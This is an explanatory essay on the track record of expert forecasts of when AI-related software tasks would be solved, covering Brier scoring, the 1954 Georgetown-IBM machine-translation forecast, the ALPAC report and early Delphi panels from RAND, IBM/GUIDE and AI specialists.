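# How accurate expert forecasts of when AI-related software tasks would be solved have been

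## What a task forecast is and how it is scored

Since the 1950s, experts have predicted when software would be able to do particular tasks, such as translating a text, taking dictation, linking data from different sources, or writing a working program. A task forecast states that software will do a particular task by a certain date, or gives a probability that it will. Many of these dates have now passed, so we can check how often the experts were right, and in particular how often the tasks they placed a few years away were solved in about that time.

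Forecasts of general or human-level AI are much harder to check than task forecasts, partly because forecasters define the event differently. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that collects such forecasts, gives the example of two researchers who were asked in interviews when machines would be roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took that to mean a machine that processes information on much the same principles as a person, even if its abilities differ. Nils Nilsson took it to mean a machine that can do around 80% of human jobs. Even when two people have the same event in mind, one may "predict" the year in which it becomes more likely than not and the other the year in which it is almost certain. An outsider can more easily test whether a program transcribes a given recording with no more errors than a typist, but even a task forecast needs definite wording.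 Luu's *futurist predictions* reviews the records of several well-known forecasters and finds Alvin Toffler's predictions mostly too vague to score.

### Feasible, available, in common use

Resolving a forecast means deciding afterwards whether and when the event happened. Whoever decides must first define "solved". A task is feasible when a laboratory can do it, available when a product does it, and in common use when most of the people concerned use that product. These stages can be years or even decades apart.

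The choice of definition can decide whether a forecast counts as correct, as a prediction about dictation software shows. *Bill Gates’ predictions about speech recognition* (Schreiber, 2006) quotes Gates, then the head of Microsoft, as saying in October 1997 that speech would become "a standard part of the interface" within ten years. Programs that typed what a user said were already on sale. *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology* (Moore) records that Dragon NaturallySpeaking swept the product awards at the COMDEX trade show a month later, and that a London shop was selling a dictation package for £9.99 by May 1999. If "standard" means only that customers could buy the software, the forecast was already true when Gates made it. If it means that most new computers came with dictation, or that most people dictated, he was wrong. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore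 and Marxer, 2023) reports a survey of speech researchers from 2009, two years after his deadline, in which the median answers were 2015 for when most new computers would have dictation and "never" for when most text would be dictated.

The stages also don't always come in the order laboratory, shop, office, because the standard of performance can shift. People were buying dictation software some twenty years before Microsoft's Xuedong Huang claimed, in August 2017, that his company's speech recognition had reached human parity. The forecasts "computers will take dictation" and "computers will take dictation as well as a typist" look similar but may come true decades apart.

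Feasibility is probably the hardest stage to resolve. In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers estimated when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible. The questionnaire defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Laboratories do not always choose to, and they do not publish everything, so Levermore (2023), who later scored the answers, could use only public demonstrations. His 90% interval for the number of tasks solved ran from 7 to 15. Claims about use can be just as hard to resolve. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for certain projects inside Meta, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* lists among those due in 2026. The prediction is specific enough to score, but outsiders cannot check it because only Meta can count the code.

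How serious a miss is also depends on the lead time, which is the number of years between the day an expert makes a forecast and the date it names. For example, two forecasts might each name a date five years too early. If the first had a lead time of three years, the task took eight, more than two and a half times as long as the expert expected. If the second had a lead time of thirty years, the task took thirty-five, and the forecast was fairly good.

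### Remarks, targets and surveys

Some task forecasts are remarks that a single expert made in an interview, talk or book. For example, according to Moore's timeline, Huang said in January 2016 that speech recognition would match humans within three years. Such remarks seldom include a probability or a definition of what would count as solving the task.

Others are targets that a programme sets for itself. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mentions Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, announced in 1981. A target reflects what its planners hope for and what they think a funder will pay for, as well as what they expect, so a missed target is weaker evidence about their beliefs than a missed forecast.

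In a survey, many experts answer the same question, including those who think the task is far off. The most useful surveys are repeated years later with people in the same field. Speech researchers responded to a shared set of statements five times between 1997 and 2021 at the IEEE workshop on Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding (ASRU). The 2009 answers on dictation come from these ASRU surveys.

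People remember individual remarks, but these are a biased sample of what experts believed, partly because some experts have more reason to speak than others. A researcher who expects a machine to match humans in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than one who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* adds that people who compile forecasts can make this bias worse. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test (roughly, pass for human in conversation) by 2029, and one collection included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but omitted Kapor's. Surveys should be less biased, since people usually answer anonymously and agree to take part before they see the questions. AI Impacts compared surveys with individual public predictions of human-level AI and estimated, very roughly, that their medians differed by less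 than a decade. It did not measure the difference for narrow tasks.

Retelling adds more bias, because a spectacular failure makes a better anecdote than a date that was about right. Muehlhauser went back to the original sources of the most quoted early forecasts and judged that the optimism of the period was real but smaller than the anecdotes suggest. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the article contains at least one other error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but he also listed kinds of jobs in which people would keep their advantage. The 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were more cautious. Only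 27% of them expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought it was more than fifty years away.

A list of famous failed predictions, in AI or elsewhere, can't give a success rate because it leaves out the total number of predictions made. Some of the famous failures may not even be real. According to Pogue, Gates never said that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, perhaps the most quoted bad prediction in technology. Turchin noticed that only some of the predictions in *The Future That Never Was*, a collection of *Popular Mechanics* predictions from 1902 to 1969, had failed spectacularly.

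### Medians and the Delphi method

People who answer a survey give different dates. The usual summary is the median forecast, the date with half the answers earlier and half later. Unlike an average, a median can still be calculated when some people answer "never". If more than half of them do, the median is "never".

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, argues for using the median of a group's answers. In the worst case, the true date is later than every answer, and the median is still at least as close to it as the earlier half of the answers are. If the true date lies somewhere among the answers, the median is generally closer than more than half of them. Someone who cannot tell the better experts from the worse ones therefore does at least as well with the median as with an expert picked at random. Dalkey admits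 that this guarantee is weak. If all the experts share a mistake, the median contains it too.

The Delphi method is meant to improve on a plain median. It grew out of work that Dalkey and Olaf Helmer did at RAND in 1953. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers then send them a summary of the answers, often with the reasons people gave, and the experts answer again and may change their minds. After the last round, the organisers combine the answers, typically by taking the median. Anonymity is meant to prevent the most talkative experts from dominating and to let people disagree with their bosses.

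*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a large early trial with 82 respondents in six panels and four questionnaires about two months apart. In one round, each expert spread a probability over several future periods, and the organisers used this to calculate the year by which that expert gave the event an even chance. For reliable weather forecasts, the median of those years was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988, so a quarter of the years fell before 1972 and a quarter after 1988. For chemical control over heredity, the quartiles moved from 1982 and 2033 in one round to 1989 and 2015 in the next. The experts may have persuaded each other, but the organisers had also sharpened the wording of the question between rounds, and Gordon and Helmer conjectured that this explained much of the narrowing. A panel can also converge on the wrong year, so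 narrower quartiles don't show that its forecast has become more accurate.

Dalkey reports evidence from experiments in 1968 that the procedure can make answers more accurate. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions that could be settled with an almanac. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the group's estimate worse and anonymous feedback made it better. This is decent evidence about pooling half-remembered facts, but it applies less well to predicting the date of an invention, because forecasters have no known answer to recall.

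### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecast that gives only a date can be scored only by how many years early or late it was. A probability allows a fuller assessment, but old forecasts rarely include one. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) studied the track record of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much, partly because forecasters had rarely stated how confident they were.

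Forecasts stated as probabilities can be checked for calibration, the match between those probabilities and how often the events happen. About half of the events to which an expert gives 50% should occur, so a single event that fails to occur doesn't show poor calibration. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gives an early example, a series of 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. Rain fell 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 20%, which is consistent with the forecasts, but only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but they were far too confident when they predicted rain.

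Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Somebody who knows that it rains on 30% of days, and says 30% every morning, is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. Brier's score takes account of both things. In the form in general use today it is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

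Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability for event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Three invented forecasts show the working:

| Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 50% | No | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.27, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.09. Somebody who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25 whatever happened, because every gap would have been 0.5. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives 0.18 and 0.50 here.) Three forecasts are far too few to rank anybody, since the score would have been 0.36 instead of 0.09 if the 90% event had not happened.

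Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed, and the algebra bears him out. Suppose an expert believes an event has probability $q$ and announces $p$. By the expert's own lights the score to expect is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

and this is smallest when $p=q$. An expert who believes 70% and says 70% can expect 0.21. Rounding up to certainty raises that to 0.30.

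Scoring below 0.25 is easy, though. In the invented example, one event in three happened, so someone who said "one third" each time would have scored about 0.22 without knowing anything about the individual tasks. Weather forecasters can look up how often it rains, but there is no such record of how often software tasks get solved on time, so any baseline of this kind uses hindsight. The choice of baseline matters for scores close to 0.25, such as the 0.21 that Levermore calculated for the 2016 survey.

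### Forecasts that have not come due

Many task forecasts are still open. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave at least a 50% chance that software would be able to build a payment processing site from scratch on its own by 2028. If this happens in 2026, the event can be recorded as having occurred right away. If it has not happened by the end of that year, the forecast is still open and should not be counted as a failure.

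This asymmetry can bias an interim count. If ten tasks each have a 50% chance of being solved by 2028, and software has solved four by 2026, a tally of only the settled cases shows four successes out of four. The experts then seem much too cautious, although the final count may well be five out of ten. Tournaments have a similar problem. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which 69 of 111 questions had an answer by June 2023. The questions had horizons of six months to more than six years, and the long ones are bound to be over-represented among the 42 still open.

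The remedy is to fix a cut-off date, work out the probability experts gave for each task being solved by then, and score the forecasts for all tasks, solved or not. Levermore did this with a cut-off five and a half years after the 2016 survey. This takes some guesswork, because experts rarely give a probability for the exact cut-off date. If they said 10% within three years and 50% within ten, a straight line between the two gives about 24% at five and a half years. Levermore rounded down to 10% in such cases, which he points out makes the experts look more cautious than they were.

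## The 1954 forecast that machine translation was three to five years away

On 7 January 1954, in New York, an IBM 701 computer translated short Russian sentences into English in front of scientists, officials and reporters. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and a printer produced the English within seconds. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), reports that there were more than sixty sentences and forecasts that computers might be translating in important fields within three to five years. This is one of the earliest task forecasts with a checkable date.

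The forecaster was Léon Dostert, a linguist at Georgetown University in Washington, which ran the experiment jointly with IBM. Dostert had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and then organised simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, which many people had expected to be unworkable. The historian John Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Dostert went to the first conference on machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1952, as a sceptic and came away convinced. He thought a small working program would do more good than further theory.

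### Six rules and 250 dictionary entries

Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin chose the sentences themselves. The program's dictionary had only 250 entries (whole words, stems and endings), just enough for those sentences. Most came from organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, as in "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". About a dozen were on general topics, and newspapers preferred to quote these.

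A dictionary entry could have at most two English translations. Six rules, triggered by number tags on the entries, told the program which translation to print and in what order. The Russian word *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of", and after *nauka* ("science") it should become "of". The program worked this out in three steps:

1. It looked up *o* and found the tag 141, an instruction to check the word before.
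2. The word before was *nauka*, which had the tag 242.
3. A 241 would have selected the first translation, "about". The 242 selected the second, so the program printed "science of".

Another rule chose a translation based on what came next. For the stem *ugl-*, which could mean "coal" or "angle", the program checked the tag on the ending.

The tags encoded neither grammar nor meaning. The program translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes", depending on the tag of the word immediately before it. "Vladimir" had the tag for "appears". In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the subject is "science", but the word just before the verb in the Russian is "compounds". The sentence came out right because Garvin had given "compounds" the tag for "constitutes", which Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery".

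The sentences chosen also avoided much of what makes Russian hard to translate. None of them was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Russian has no word for "the" or "a", so Garvin wrote the few articles he needed into the dictionary entries.

Hutchins does not think the demonstration was a fraud. The program ran, and with a bigger dictionary it could have translated other chemistry sentences built on the same patterns. For the general sentences, though, Garvin had written the entries specifically to fit them. A larger team at Georgetown later examined the coding for a few months and decided not to continue with it.

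### What Dostert predicted

Dostert said in the press release that computer translation of several languages in some important fields "may well be an accomplished fact" in "five, perhaps three years."

The forecast was more cautious than its reputation suggests. "May well" is weaker than a promise, and "important functional areas" limits the forecast to certain subjects. Dostert expected to start with a separate dictionary for each technical field and to reach everyday language only later. He stressed that nobody could yet put a Russian book into the machine and get an English one out. He called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights.

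But he did not say how good the translations would be or whether people would have to correct them, although an article he published the following year suggests that he expected little more than stylistic revision.

His other estimates were bolder. He guessed that scientific and technical writing might need as many as 100 rules, and he told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. He expected machines that could read printed Russian in "possibly three to five years", according to Ubell (1954) in the *New York Herald Tribune*. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM gave the same range for a computer designed specially for translation. Translating sixty hand-picked sentences with six rules was very little evidence for these estimates.

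According to Hutchins, newspapers reported how small the experiment was, and some repeated Dostert's qualifications word for word, but they also adopted the optimistic tone of IBM's press release. In *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) told *New York Times* readers that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Some later accounts dropped the qualifications. According to the website History of Information, for example, some participants claimed that machine translation would be "a solved problem" within three to five years, a much stronger claim than Dostert's. A few writers at the time were more cautious. In February 1954, Neil Macdonald warned in the magazine *Computers and Automation* that a vast amount of work remained.

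Dostert also had a reason to sound hopeful. Hutchins thinks the demonstration was probably meant more to attract money than to show a finished method, and it worked. The Central Intelligence Agency, paying through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. The forecast was therefore partly an attempt to win funding, and we can't tell how much Dostert believed it.

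Under the 1954 forecast, machine translation should have arrived between 1957 and 1959. In 1960, a critic pointed out that no translation centre anywhere was using computers to automate even part of the work, and that nobody was planning one that would.

### "The box was in the pen"

The critic was Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician. MIT had appointed him in 1951 to study the prospects of machine translation, and he had convened the conference that changed Dostert's mind. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that researchers were pursuing an unattainable goal. His argument rests on a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finally finds it, and is very happy. The story gives the box's location in the sentence "The box was in the pen."

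Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a child's toy box. He assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows English picks the second without thinking, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that a program could determine the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. The story includes no sizes. Readers choose the playpen because they already know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen.

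Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually first asked why one couldn't give the machine this knowledge too. He thought the idea "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people also know countless things they have never stored. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

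He admitted that he did not know how often sentences like this occur, and some scientific papers might contain none. But he argued that as long as they turn up occasionally, anyone who promises translations as good as a qualified translator's has to employ an editor to check the output.

Bar-Hillel also warned that partial success looks more impressive than it is. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three options each, only 81 renderings remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and the job seems almost finished. He expected resolving the last four to take many times the effort already spent.

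Bar-Hillel's argument was sound against the programs of his day. A linguist could have added a tag to "box" that selected the playpen sense of "pen", just as Garvin had tagged "compounds", but the next sentence would have needed another tag. But the argument does not show that machines could never acquire the knowledge in some other way. Bar-Hillel slid from "nobody knows how" to "nobody can imagine how". Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and forecast that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach" that of qualified human translators.

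Others in the field shared his doubts. Oettinger (1963), who had worked on machine translation at Harvard, broadly agreed with the critique. A year later he joined a committee that would decide what the American government should do about the research.

### What ALPAC measured

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) began work in April 1964 for the three American agencies that funded most of the research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defines machine translation as producing useful text without a human translator or editor. By that standard, the committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and concluded that "none is in immediate prospect". Georgetown had tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, but had needed editors. The edited translations took slightly longer than ordinary human ones and cost more.

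ALPAC's best evidence on translation quality came from reading tests run by the American Institutes for Research. Readers answered questions about Russian documents that the US Air Force's system had translated, with or without an editor's corrections. The table compares their results with those of people who read human translations.

| Text | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
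| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The unedited output was fairly useful, but even the edited version was worse than a human translation. Nor did it save much money. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translation with editing, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency with 4,000 translators under contract, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. It also guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days, while the average document took 109 days to pass through the Air Force's system. There was no shortage of translators, since the agency used only about 300 of its 4,000 in a typical month.

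The committee also printed samples of four systems' translations of the same article on space biology. One turned "cells of different tissues" into "cages of different fabrics", and another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". These errors are much more basic than the one Bar-Hillel worried about, and a good glossary of biological terms should have prevented them.

ALPAC thought it "very unlikely" that machine translation would arrive quickly, but did not rule it out. Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, but that nobody knew how soon. Both judgements have proved more accurate than Dostert's three to five years or Bar-Hillel's "never".

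Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, lists the ALPAC committee's nine recommendations. They include better ways of evaluating translations, faster human translation, and reference works and machine aids for translators. A West German military agency had impressed the committee by using a computer to print a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small trial, translators without the glossary took on average 66% longer than those who had it. The committee wanted the government to keep funding basic research on language and computers, but it saw no case for funding machine translation as a practical project.

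### What happened to the funding

Hutchins writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made interest in the subject almost shameful. A widely used AI textbook by Russell and Norvig, which Muehlhauser quotes, goes further and states that the American government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. But Wayne State University continued its project until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Several other projects had ended before the report appeared, and Georgetown, whose system ALPAC criticised, had received no money since 1963. Hutchins also questions the committee's best-known figure, its estimate that the government had spent $20 million. He puts the amount that went to American research on machine translation nearer $12 or $13 million.

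His main criticism is that ALPAC judged the field too narrowly, considering only how American scientists and agencies could read Russian documents. It ignored other languages and the needs of international business, where a rough translation might be worth having. The reading tests therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one many people drew, which was that machine translation had failed altogether.

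ALPAC also compared the 1960s samples with sentences from the Georgetown–IBM system and found the 1954 sentences more readable. Hutchins considers the comparison unfair because Garvin had built the system's dictionary around those sentences, whereas the later programs translated an article that nobody had prepared for them. But he accepts that the quality was poor and that ALPAC was right to be sceptical.

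### From weather bulletins to language models

Researchers first got good results without much editing by keeping to one very narrow kind of text. From 1977, METEO, a University of Montreal system, translated Canadian weather bulletins from English into French. The bulletins use a small vocabulary and the same few sentence patterns, much like Garvin's chemistry sentences, except that forecasters wrote them for their own purposes. Hutchins recounts in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* that work elsewhere after ALPAC went mainly into systems that needed human help and into tools for translators.

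In the late 1980s a group at IBM dropped hand-written rules and let a program learn from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence $f$, the program looked for the English sentence $e$ with the highest value of

$$P(e)\,P(f\mid e)$$

Here $P(e)$ is the probability that somebody would write $e$ in English, which the program estimated from counts of English word sequences. $P(f\mid e)$ is the probability of $f$ as a translation of $e$, estimated from the paired texts. Such a system can learn that "pen" usually means a playpen when "toy" is nearby. But Bar-Hillel had foreseen the weakness of relying on which words tend to occur together. In "The inkstand was in the pen", the word "inkstand" suggests a writing pen, although the correct meaning is a playpen.

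Ordinary people got free translation on the web in December 1997, when the search engine AltaVista launched Babel Fish. It used Systran, a rule-based program whose developer, Peter Toma, had worked on the Georgetown project. Google introduced a statistical service in 2006, and ten years later it claimed more than 500 million users.

In late 2016 Google began to replace its statistical translation system with a neural one. A neural system represents each word of a sentence as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It then generates the translation word by word, using both the original and the translation so far. Its translations are much more fluent, and it can draw on the whole sentence instead of a few neighbouring words.

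Large language models work on the same principle, but they learn from far more text and can take in whole documents. Given the story about Little John, a current model will normally interpret "pen" as a playpen. This alone proves little, because the sentence is famous and discussions of it were probably in the training data, but such models usually handle new sentences of the same kind too. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge about the world, but the strong form of his objection, that a machine could not have such knowledge, was wrong. The models picked up a rough substitute for his universal encyclopedia from ordinary text, without anyone having to write one.

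His more modest point, that somebody must check the output as long as errors occasionally occur, still applies wherever a mistake would be costly. (It applies to human translators as well.)

### The claim of human parity

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual judges scored individual sentences and did not rate the professional translations significantly higher than the machine's. This standard was more demanding than the 2016 survey's, which was to translate as well as an untrained person fluent in both languages.

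Later that year Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk tested the claim by asking professional translators to compare the human and machine versions, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole documents. The translators preferred the human version more strongly when they saw whole documents, probably because some mistakes can't be seen in a single sentence, such as translating a name in two different ways or using a pronoun that doesn't fit the previous paragraph. Microsoft's result depended on showing the judges one sentence at a time.

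Researchers compare translation systems every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In recent rounds, judges have sometimes rated the best systems as highly as professional translations, at least for widely used languages. The organisers responded in 2025 by choosing harder texts and presenting them as whole documents. That round covered 30 language pairs, but people judged the output for only about half of them, and the rest have only automatic scores.

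Languages with little written material are still much harder to translate, because the systems have less text to learn from. The 2025 round included translation into Maasai, an East African language with very few translated texts. A high score for English into German is not evidence that a system can translate well into languages like Maasai.

### How late the forecast was

The size of Dostert's error depends on what he meant by "an accomplished fact". The table counts from 1959, the later of his two dates.

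| Meaning of "solved" | Year | Years late |
|---|---|---|
| An institution has a working system that gives rough translations in technical fields | 1963 | 4 |
| A system translates one narrow kind of text with little editing | 1977 | 18 |
| Anyone with web access can get rough translations in several languages | 1997 | 38 |
| Hundreds of millions of people use machine translation | 2016 at the latest | Up to 57 |
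| A system matches professionals on single news sentences | 2018 (Microsoft's claim) | 59 |
| Systems match professionals on whole documents, in most subjects and languages | Not by October 2026 | At least 67 |

The 1963 date refers to the Georgetown systems running by then at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, in Italy. They translated only from Russian into English, and the quality was poor. If they count as a solution, the task took nine years instead of five, an ordinary delay for a research project.

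However, Dostert spoke of "several languages" and seems to have expected text that needed little correction. By that standard, neither the Georgetown systems nor METEO, which handled one pair of languages and one subject, would qualify, and the forecast came true some time after 1977, at least eighteen years late. Many people took him to mean the professional standard in the last row, which he never promised and which has still not been met after more than seventy years.

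## Expert panels and programme targets from 1964 to 1992

Dostert spoke only for himself, but between 1963 and 1973 three Delphi studies collected forecasts from groups of people about when software tasks would be solved. The participants were a mixed group at RAND, IBM and its customers, and specialists in artificial intelligence. Some of their forecasts were thirty or forty years too early, others were about right, and a few were too late.

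### RAND's mixed panels

Two of the six panels in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 RAND study forecast when software tasks would be solved, one on automation and the other on scientific breakthroughs. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people for the whole study. Of the 82 who answered at least once, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel's questionnaire drew an average of fourteen or fifteen responses a round, some from members of other panels, who could answer questions outside their own field.

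Gordon and Helmer printed only a few of the medians as numbers and drew the rest as bars on charts. The charts list the tasks in order of their medians, so any unprinted median must lie between the nearest printed ones. "Automated language translators", for example, come after ultra-light building materials (1971) and before reliable weather forecasts (1975), so the science panel's median for translation was between 1971 and 1975. By the same reasoning, its median for a central data store with wide access for information retrieval was between 1975 and 1983.

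The automation panel forecast dates between 1974 and 1979 for several tasks, including direct links from stores to banks to check credit and record purchases, automatic libraries that look up and copy material, automated searching of legal information, and automatic translation with correct grammar. Its median forecast for the widespread use of automatic decision-making in management was 1979, with quartiles of 1977 and 1997. It expected automated interpretation of medical symptoms between 1979 and 1990.

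For gradual developments, the organisers told the science panel to estimate when the effect on society would stop being negligible, a point somewhere between availability and common use. They later admitted that many of the study's questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous.

The wording of one item seems to have affected the forecasts a great deal. The automation panel was first asked a loosely worded question about machine intelligence, and at least about a quarter of the answers were "never". The organisers then asked about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median forecast was 1995. In the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only the ability to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000.

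Panel members also gave the year by which they were 90% sure each event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they gave the event an even chance. A panel that gave a task an even chance of being solved within ten years, for example, was usually 90% sure it would be solved within eighteen. The gap shows how much delay the experts had allowed for.

### IBM and its customers

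IBM ran a forecasting study jointly with GUIDE, an association of organisations that used IBM computers, to help it decide what equipment to develop. The panel came from GUIDE's members and from across IBM. According to Wylie's *GUIDE/IBM Study of Advanced Applications*, the organisers chose people for their reputation, responsibilities and experience, and tried not to take too many from any one industry. Over four questionnaires, the panel proposed 134 new uses of computers and estimated dates for the 108 most important.

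The organisers wanted to know what users intended to do and when, "independent of technological constraints". Panel members listed the technical capabilities that each application would need, but they were not supposed to let doubts about those capabilities limit what they envisaged. The dates are therefore partly forecasts of demand, and a company could correctly predict that it would want a program by 1985 even if nobody wrote one until decades later.

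IBM first summarised the panel's results in December 1970, and Wylie later combined them into a description of the world in 1985. Office workers would edit, hyphenate and proofread text at terminals, file it electronically and send internal mail by computer. Businesses would buy access to central stores of information such as patents and freight rates. More than one family in a hundred would have a home terminal for news, banking and lessons. In 20% of metropolitan areas, shoppers could pay by presenting an identification card, and computers would check and debit their accounts.

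Most of these predictions were about right. In 1984 the US Census Bureau found computers in about 8% of American homes, although few were connected to anything. In France the state telephone operator had distributed more than a million Minitel terminals by the end of 1985, enough for about one household in twenty. Paying from a bank account at the till took longer, and most Americans first did it in the 1990s.

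The panel was much too optimistic about programs that would do intellectual work. Wylie's description of 1985 includes systems "capable of creative engineering design", which would design a new product from a customer's requirements and write the instructions for manufacturing it. Other systems would write strategic plans for companies, or read research results and propose the principles behind them. The closest program in commercial use by the mid-1980s was probably R1, which configured customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation. Muehlhauser quotes an estimate that R1 was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986. But R1 only chose existing parts from a catalogue, following rules that people had written.

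Wylie pointed out that forecasts can help bring about what they predict, and called the Delphi method a tool "for shaping the future". This makes the study's accuracy harder to judge, because one of its correct forecasts was of something the forecaster could build. IBM sold an office mail system, PROFS, from the early 1980s. No company could do the same with creative design software, because nobody knew how to write it.

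### Specialists in artificial intelligence

The third study put the question to people who were trying to build such programs. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) thought that machines were still far from matching the complexity of human thought. They instead asked specialists about particular products, requesting one date for a prototype of each and another for a commercial version. The same four researchers described the results in an article in IEEE Spectrum (1974), a magazine for electrical engineers. The article gives rounded dates for the prototypes but none for the commercial versions.

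Forty-one specialists took part. They expected prototypes of these software products:

- A system that identifies people by voice, fingerprints or face, by the late 1970s.
- A program that takes spoken questions and orders from a sales catalogue, by about 1980.
- A program that diagnoses illness from test results and a patient's answers, by about 1980.
- A player of chess, Go, bridge, Scrabble and other games that can learn a new game as a person would, by 1980.
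- A tutor that interacts with a student almost as well as a human teacher, by the early 1980s.
- A system that monitors streams of information, connects the facts and draws conclusions, by the early 1980s.
- A typewriter that takes dictation at normal speed with no more errors than a human typist, by the mid-1980s.

The organisers also held a workshop in which engineers imagined advising a company on which of 21 intelligent products to develop. The engineers agreed that all 21 would probably be available within fifteen years, or by about 1989.

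Systems in 1974 were still far from what the specialists forecast. According to the article, a voice typewriter could reliably handle about 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time. The specialists expected it to cover the whole language at full speed in roughly a decade. A catalogue program could handle about 500 items. Each game program played a single game, using knowledge that programmers had written by hand.

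The four researchers described these obstacles in the article. Computers could not find a good way to represent a problem, pick out the important objects in a scene, or ignore irrelevant facts. One of the article's examples resembles Bar-Hillel's toy box. In a passage about a car that runs over a toy in a driveway, "it" first refers to the accident, then to the toy, and finally to the driveway, which "had to be repaved". To understand the last "it", a reader needs to know that people repave driveways. The tutor and the typewriter both depended on solving this problem, and nobody had a method for it.

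They also knew that forecasters tend to overestimate what will happen soon and underestimate what will happen later, but knowing this did not remove the bias. Critics they contacted thought the field had made little significant progress, and one compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of reaching the moon. The panel was made up of people who had chosen to work on the subject, so that critic's view could not move the median much.

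The article also reports weaknesses in the survey. The three rounds took about five hours of each expert's time, and some who disliked the approach answered half-heartedly. Weighting answers by self-rated expertise in each product achieved little, because experts tended to underrate themselves and novices to overrate themselves, leaving most people rated "moderately expert".

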